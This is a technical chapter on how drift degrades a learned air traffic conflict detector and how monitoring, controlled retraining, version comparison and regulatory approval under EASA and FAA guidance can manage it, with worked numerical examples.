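After approval, a learned module stays the same while the traffic around it changes. Airlines open routes and buy new types of aircraft, and control centres move sector boundaries and revise procedures. A module that performed well in its parallel run can therefore become less accurate. Retraining it on newer data may restore its accuracy, but the evidence for the old version may not apply to the new one.

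### Why a fixed model loses accuracy

*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), which reports practitioners' experience, distinguishes data drift from concept drift. Data drift is a change in P(X), which is how often each kind of input X occurs. Concept drift is a change in the function that links inputs to outcomes, so the same input now has a different correct answer.

Suppose a conflict detector is wrong about 1% of pairs in level flight and 10% of pairs in which an aircraft is climbing or descending. If 90% of pairs are level, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. A new airport nearby then brings more climbing traffic, so only 60% of pairs are level. This change in the inputs, called data drift, raises the error rate to 4.6%, although the detector is as good as before on each kind of pair.

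A change to a letter of agreement can cause concept drift. For example, two centres might lower the level at which flights must enter the neighbouring sector from 360 to 320. A flight at level 380 that used to descend to 360, passing 2,000 feet above crossing traffic at 340, would now descend through 340. The detector would receive the same positions, speeds and headings as before, but the correct prediction would be different.

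The collapse of air travel in 2020 probably caused both kinds of drift. European traffic fell by about 90% within weeks. With so few aircraft in a sector, controllers can let more flights take direct routes, so a model that has learned to expect a turn at a certain point will often be wrong. New data also became scarce. Reducing traffic from a hundred aircraft to ten reduces the number of pairs from 4,950 to 45, so a set of pairs that took 15 days to collect in normal traffic would have taken more than four years. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* quotes a practitioner whose team knew during the pandemic that its data had changed but had to wait for enough new data to retrain.

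Retraining also fails if the inputs no longer contain the information that determines the outcome. If flights now turn only when a military area is active, and the detector has no input for whether it is active, more records of the same kind will not help much. Developers have to add that input, which is a larger change than retraining.

Retraining helps where drift is frequent and outcomes are easy to observe. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) found that retrained models predicted delays better than models trained only once. This result doesn't transfer directly to predicting conflicts, because every flight's delay is eventually known, but after a controller intervenes, no one can observe whether the two aircraft would have come too close.

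Some changes recur and need no retraining if developers prepare for them. AISA's detector was trained only on June traffic, so winter traffic would have looked like drift. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes developers responsible for considering, before approval, the range of conditions a product will meet during its life. A full year of records would cover seasonal changes but would be unlikely to cover a rare disruption such as a pandemic.

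### Finding drift in the logs

EASA expects applicants to decide before approval which data the system will record in service. They should also define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that show whether their design assumptions still hold. EASA names an existing procedure that could serve this purpose for aircraft, but as of its 2024 guidance, the equivalent for air traffic control had yet to be developed.

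Data drift is the easier kind to find because it can be detected from the inputs alone. If 10% of flights in the training data were climbing or descending and 14% of 2,000 recent flights are, the difference is six standard errors and almost certainly real. But with 200,000 recent flights, even a rise from 10% to 10.2% would be statistically significant, although it would raise the error rate in the example above by less than 0.02 percentage points. The threshold should therefore depend on how much a change affects errors. Checking one input at a time can also miss new combinations, such as slow aircraft at high levels. To find these, engineers can train a second model to tell old records from new ones. If it can do so on records it has not seen, the inputs have changed.

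Engineers need outcomes to find concept drift. They can take pairs of aircraft that received no instruction, group them by similar inputs, and compare each logged prediction with the distance at which the two aircraft passed. Because failed cross-checks don't depend on the outcome, they give an earlier but less certain sign of drift.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
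| More inputs unlike the training data, with steady errors on familiar inputs | Data drift | Use the fallback calculation for unfamiliar inputs and collect data |
| Familiar inputs, but growing errors on one route from a certain date | Concept drift, such as a new procedure | Find the procedure and decide whether to retrain |
| Steady inputs and errors, but more failed cross-checks | An outdated rule or fact in the graph | Correct the graph |
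| A sudden change for all aircraft at once | A fault in a data feed | Repair the feed and keep its records out of the training data |

Suppose a centre receives 500 warnings a week and normally 2% of them, or ten, fail the cross-check. If the failures are independent, an alarm set at 20 failures a week would go off by chance in about one week in 300. If the failure rate doubled, the alarm would be slightly more likely than not to go off in the first week, and almost 80% likely to go off within two. A doubling in missed conflicts could take years to notice because misses are so rare. In practice, failed cross-checks cluster on stormy days, so the threshold would have to be higher.

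### Offline retraining and learning in operation

In offline retraining, developers retrain the model away from live traffic and release a new fixed version. In online learning, the model changes while it is in use, so the version handling traffic in the evening may differ from the morning's.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. According to Halldale, EASA's first rule proposal has the same limit. The draft Issue 03 includes reinforcement learning, but this does not have to take place in service, because developers can train such a model in a simulator and then freeze it.

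The FAA also allows developers to record operational data and retrain a model offline, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The roadmap treats learning in operation as a research topic. Nobody can qualify each version of a constantly changing model, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA suggests this may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

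Developers can update a model only so often because each version must be assured. If training and approval take four months, a version trained on December's traffic enters service in April or later. Retraining at that pace can adapt the model to a lasting change in procedures, but not to one that comes and goes within weeks.

### A controlled retraining cycle

For the new level in the letter of agreement, a retraining cycle could run like this:

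1. Trigger. The provider knows the date of the change, so it need not wait for an alarm. But it has no records of the new traffic yet. Until it does, the system can calculate conflicts for the affected flights from their planned routes and levels.
2. Data collection. Engineers gather several weeks of new traffic and remove old records that reflect the former level, because their outcomes are now wrong. They keep the other old records, since training only on new data can make a model forget what it learned before. They also set aside whole days for testing.
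3. Labelling. Engineers determine the correct answer for each pair, including pairs that a controller separated.
4. Training. Developers keep the algorithm, inputs and settings the same, so that any difference comes from the data. If training has a random element, they repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. Comparison. Both versions run on the same test cases, and reviewers examine the cases in which their answers differ.
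6. Safety impact analysis. Engineers list the safety claims that depend on the model and decide which need new evidence.
7. Approval. In European air traffic control, a new version counts as another change to the provider's system, and any approval by the authority covers the complete change, including new instructions for controllers.
8. Deployment. The new version first runs silently beside the current one. The provider then switches at a quiet hour, in neighbouring sectors together, so that two controllers coordinating a flight do not get predictions from different versions.
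9. Rollback. The old version stays installed with its settings. Going back to it also brings back its errors about the new level, so the provider should decide beforehand whether the route calculation would be a safer fallback for those flights.

### When a better average hides new failures

Suppose the old version is right in 97% of 10,000 test cases and the new version in 98%. The new version corrects 197 of the old version's 300 errors but gets 97 cases wrong that the old version got right, which is 1% of the old version's 9,700 correct cases.

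Whether the new version is safer depends on what those cases are. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 pairs are real conflicts and the old version missed six. The new version finds four of those six, but 12 of its 97 new errors are conflicts that the old version found, so it misses 14 in total.

| | Old version | New version | Warning if either version warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9,700 | 9,800 | 9,619 |
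| Missed conflicts | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| False alarms | 294 | 186 | 379 |

The new version has the better average score because it gives 108 fewer false alarms, but it misses more than twice as many conflicts. A statistical test on all the cases would strongly favour the new version. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, warns against deploying an update just because its average score has improved.

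The safety assessment relied on the old version handling the 97 cases correctly, and controllers may have learned to expect a warning in such situations. The new errors may also have something in common. If 90 of them involve one type of business jet that appears in only 120 test cases, the new version gets at least three quarters of that type's cases wrong.

Reviewers should therefore examine each conflict that the old version caught and the new one missed, and look for a common cause before approving the new version. Running both versions and warning whenever either detects a conflict would reduce the misses to two, but it would produce twice as many false alarms as the new version alone and require the provider to maintain two models. Alternatively, the provider could add more cases of the affected kind to the training data and repeat the comparison on fresh test cases.

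Showing that a version has no such failures takes a lot of data. Even if the new version had found all 94 conflicts that the old one found, the 95% upper limit on the share of such conflicts it would miss in future would be about 3%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would require the new version to find about 3,000 such conflicts without missing any, which is five months of traffic at a centre with 20 a day.

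### When correct warnings look false

Controllers act on the detector's warnings, which changes the training data for the next version. Suppose the detector correctly warns about 100 pairs of aircraft, and controllers turn or climb an aircraft in 98 of them. The recorded tracks then show two conflicts and 98 safe passes. If engineers label the pairs by how close the aircraft came, they will mislabel the 98 correct warnings as false alarms.

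A model trained on these labels would give similar pairs a 2% probability of conflict and stop warning about them. Mixing in older data would only reduce the effect. If half the training pairs were old and all labelled as conflicts, and half were new with 2% labelled as conflicts, the model would estimate a 51% probability. A small change in the inputs could then switch the warning on or off.

The same effect can distort monitoring. If controllers at first resolve 60% of the predicted conflicts before they develop and later resolve 98%, the share of warnings followed by a conflict in the recorded tracks falls from 40% to 2%. If a drop in that share automatically triggered retraining, the module would be retrained because controllers were using it more effectively.

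Leaving out every pair that received an instruction does not solve the problem, because it removes most of the conflicts. Engineers have better options, though each has a weakness:

- They can label the pairs by calculating how the flights would have continued, as in a parallel run. The model may then learn to copy the errors of that calculation.
- They can shift tracks in time, as AISA's researchers did. The turns that controllers ordered because of other aircraft remain in the tracks, and an effective module may make them earlier and more common.
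- They can ask controllers to record which instructions were for separation. This gives the most direct evidence but adds work at busy moments, when controllers are most likely to skip it.

This problem is smaller for a module that predicts each aircraft's path, because the track up to the instruction is still a valid training example.

### An experiment with online retraining

Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, describe a framework for models that continue to learn in use. They work at a US Navy aircraft research centre and want to track aircraft automatically on the decks of ships. Their framework has these main parts:

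- several small neural networks, the "experts", each trained on a different range of conditions
- a manager, which weighs the experts' answers by how far it can trust each one
- a monitor, which compares the system's condition with its requirements and can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down
- a retrainer and a replacer, which group unfamiliar images for further training and swap confidently classified live images into the training data
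- a predictor and a certifier, which simulate likely future data and estimate how long the system will continue to meet its requirements

Each expert has a reserved set of weights and an active set that changes with training. By default, the active set replaces the reserved set only if the active set meets the safety and performance standards and the reserved set does not. An optional setting also allows the replacement when both sets meet the standards but the active set performs better. A human supervisor must approve the replacement unless that requirement is switched off.

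The researchers tested the framework on small images of handwritten-style digits, which they rotated to imitate changing conditions. One network, trained on 80 images rotated by up to 10 degrees, classified all the test images correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% at 90 to 120. To detect unfamiliar images, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The reconstruction was worse for images further from the training range. But a monitor that rejected every image outside that range would have discarded those at 10 to 20 degrees, which the classifier got right.

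In the next test, the rotation increased while the system ran. Retraining made no significant difference when the rotation changed quickly. When it changed slowly, retraining combined with fast replacement of the training data kept accuracy higher and greatly extended the usable range. With slow replacement, or with no retraining, the monitor reported that the system no longer met its requirements.

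The evidence is thin. The researchers averaged only three runs for each setting. They give the fast change as 10 degrees per step and the slow one as 5 to 20, so the two rates, as described, overlap. They did not test the predictor or the certifier, so recertification, the part of most interest to an aviation authority, exists only as a design.

Like all such systems, the monitor also cannot measure accuracy on live data because the data is unlabelled, so it relies on trust scores that correlated with accuracy in the experiment. The replacer uses the system's own confident answers as labels, so if the system is confidently wrong, it will train on its mistake. The framework keeps a separate test set to detect forgetting, but that set cannot reveal errors in conditions it does not contain.

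In the slides *A Framework for Certification of Continuous Learning Systems*, O'Shea (2022) adds that the same framework's monitor shuts the system down if performance falls too far to recover. In a control room, a shutdown is safe only if controllers notice it at once and can handle the traffic without the module.

### How much evidence carries over

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, normally describes the system as its designers understood it before it entered service. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a paper on drones, describes dynamic safety cases, which use evidence from operation to update the confidence in each claim. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a detector misses at most 0.5% of conflicts, or one in 200, and the detector then misses three of 200 in service. If the true miss rate were 0.5%, three or more misses would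 occur about 8% of the time, so the result weakens the claim without refuting it. The provider might restrict the module's use while investigating.

A new version raises a harder question, because the operational evidence belongs to its predecessor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes tracing which claims depend on the part that has changed. An update that keeps its agreed interface with the rest of the system may need only local checks, while a change to the boundary between parts may invalidate several other claims. The paper presents the rules for deciding this as work still to be done. For the conflict detector, the division might look like this:

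| Change | Evidence that may carry over | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data, with the same inputs and domain | Requirements, code that runs the model, display trials | Data checks, test results, comparison of versions |
| A new input, such as the status of a military area | Requirements for the output, display trials | The same, plus input processing, timing and the operational design domain |
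| A lower sector floor, with many more descents | Most of the code and interface tests | The same as for newer data, plus the domain and the safety assessment |
| A new definition of the warning, such as 5 miles instead of 10 | Checks on the recorded tracks | Labels, model tests, graph rules, display trials, controller training and safety assessment |

When only the training data has changed, developers can also reuse individual test results by replaying the old log through the new version. Where both versions give the same answer, the earlier judgement still applies. In the example of 10,000 cases, the versions disagree on 294, and reviewers have to judge only those. But the replay covers only past traffic, and the retraining was necessary because traffic had changed, so developers also need to run new tests for the new conditions.

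A change outside the model can invalidate evidence about it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists new sensors, software libraries, users and network connections among the changes that call for an impact analysis. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, and the paper's proposed cycle of monitoring and revalidation doesn't require full recertification after every observation.

These proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern drones, robots or learned systems in general. They offer a plausible way to organise evidence, but they don't show that a retrained air traffic module stayed safe over several versions.

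### Approving changes in advance

An authority could approve a plan for retraining instead of examining every version in full. The plan would fix the algorithm, the inputs and the operational design domain, and specify how engineers collect and label data. It would also set the tests that each version must pass and the changes that require a full review. A version within those limits could enter service after a short check.

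The FAA's roadmap could allow a plan like this, because it calls for assurance methods that are "sufficient and proportional" for a revision without specifying them. The plan would suit routine updates with newer data from the same sector, but not a lower sector floor, which changes the domain.

Tests fixed in advance find only the failures that someone expected. AISA's researchers looked beyond the usual scores and so discovered that their detector's errors grew near the closest point of approach. A test plan written before that discovery would have missed the fault in every version of the detector.

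Small losses can also accumulate. If a plan allows each version to lose up to 0.5% of the conflicts its predecessor found, 12 monthly updates could lose almost 6% without breaking the rule. Each version should therefore also perform at least as well as the one the authority originally examined, on a set of conflicts that developers do not use for training.

### Changing the graph with the model

If the new version was trained on many descents but the graph still holds the old training statistics, the cross-check will treat descending aircraft as unfamiliar and withhold predictions about them, so controllers will see no benefit from the retraining. If the new training data leave out a kind of flight that the old data included, the cross-check will accept inputs of a kind the new version was never trained on.

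The tolerances may need to change too. If engineers allowed a larger difference from the calculated distance because the old version was often 3 miles off, the same tolerance may hide errors in a better version. The test for sudden jumps should restart when the new version takes over, because a prediction of 4 miles from the old version followed by 7 from the new one does not mean the traffic has changed.

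Rules about procedures must change on the date the procedure changes, which may be months before a retrained model is ready. From that date, a check against a graph with the new crossing level will correctly flag the old detector's outputs for the affected flights. If engineers keep the old rule to avoid these flags, the check will miss the detector's errors on those flights.

The provider should release the model, its training statistics, its measured performance and the cross-check settings together under one version number. Sridhar and colleagues propose an "Assurance Profile" for learned systems, similar to a nutrition label, which could give reviewers the same information in readable form. A constraint in the graph can require every prediction to carry the version number of the active statistics and settings. If someone updates one part and forgets another, validation will fail before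 the prediction reaches the controller's display.
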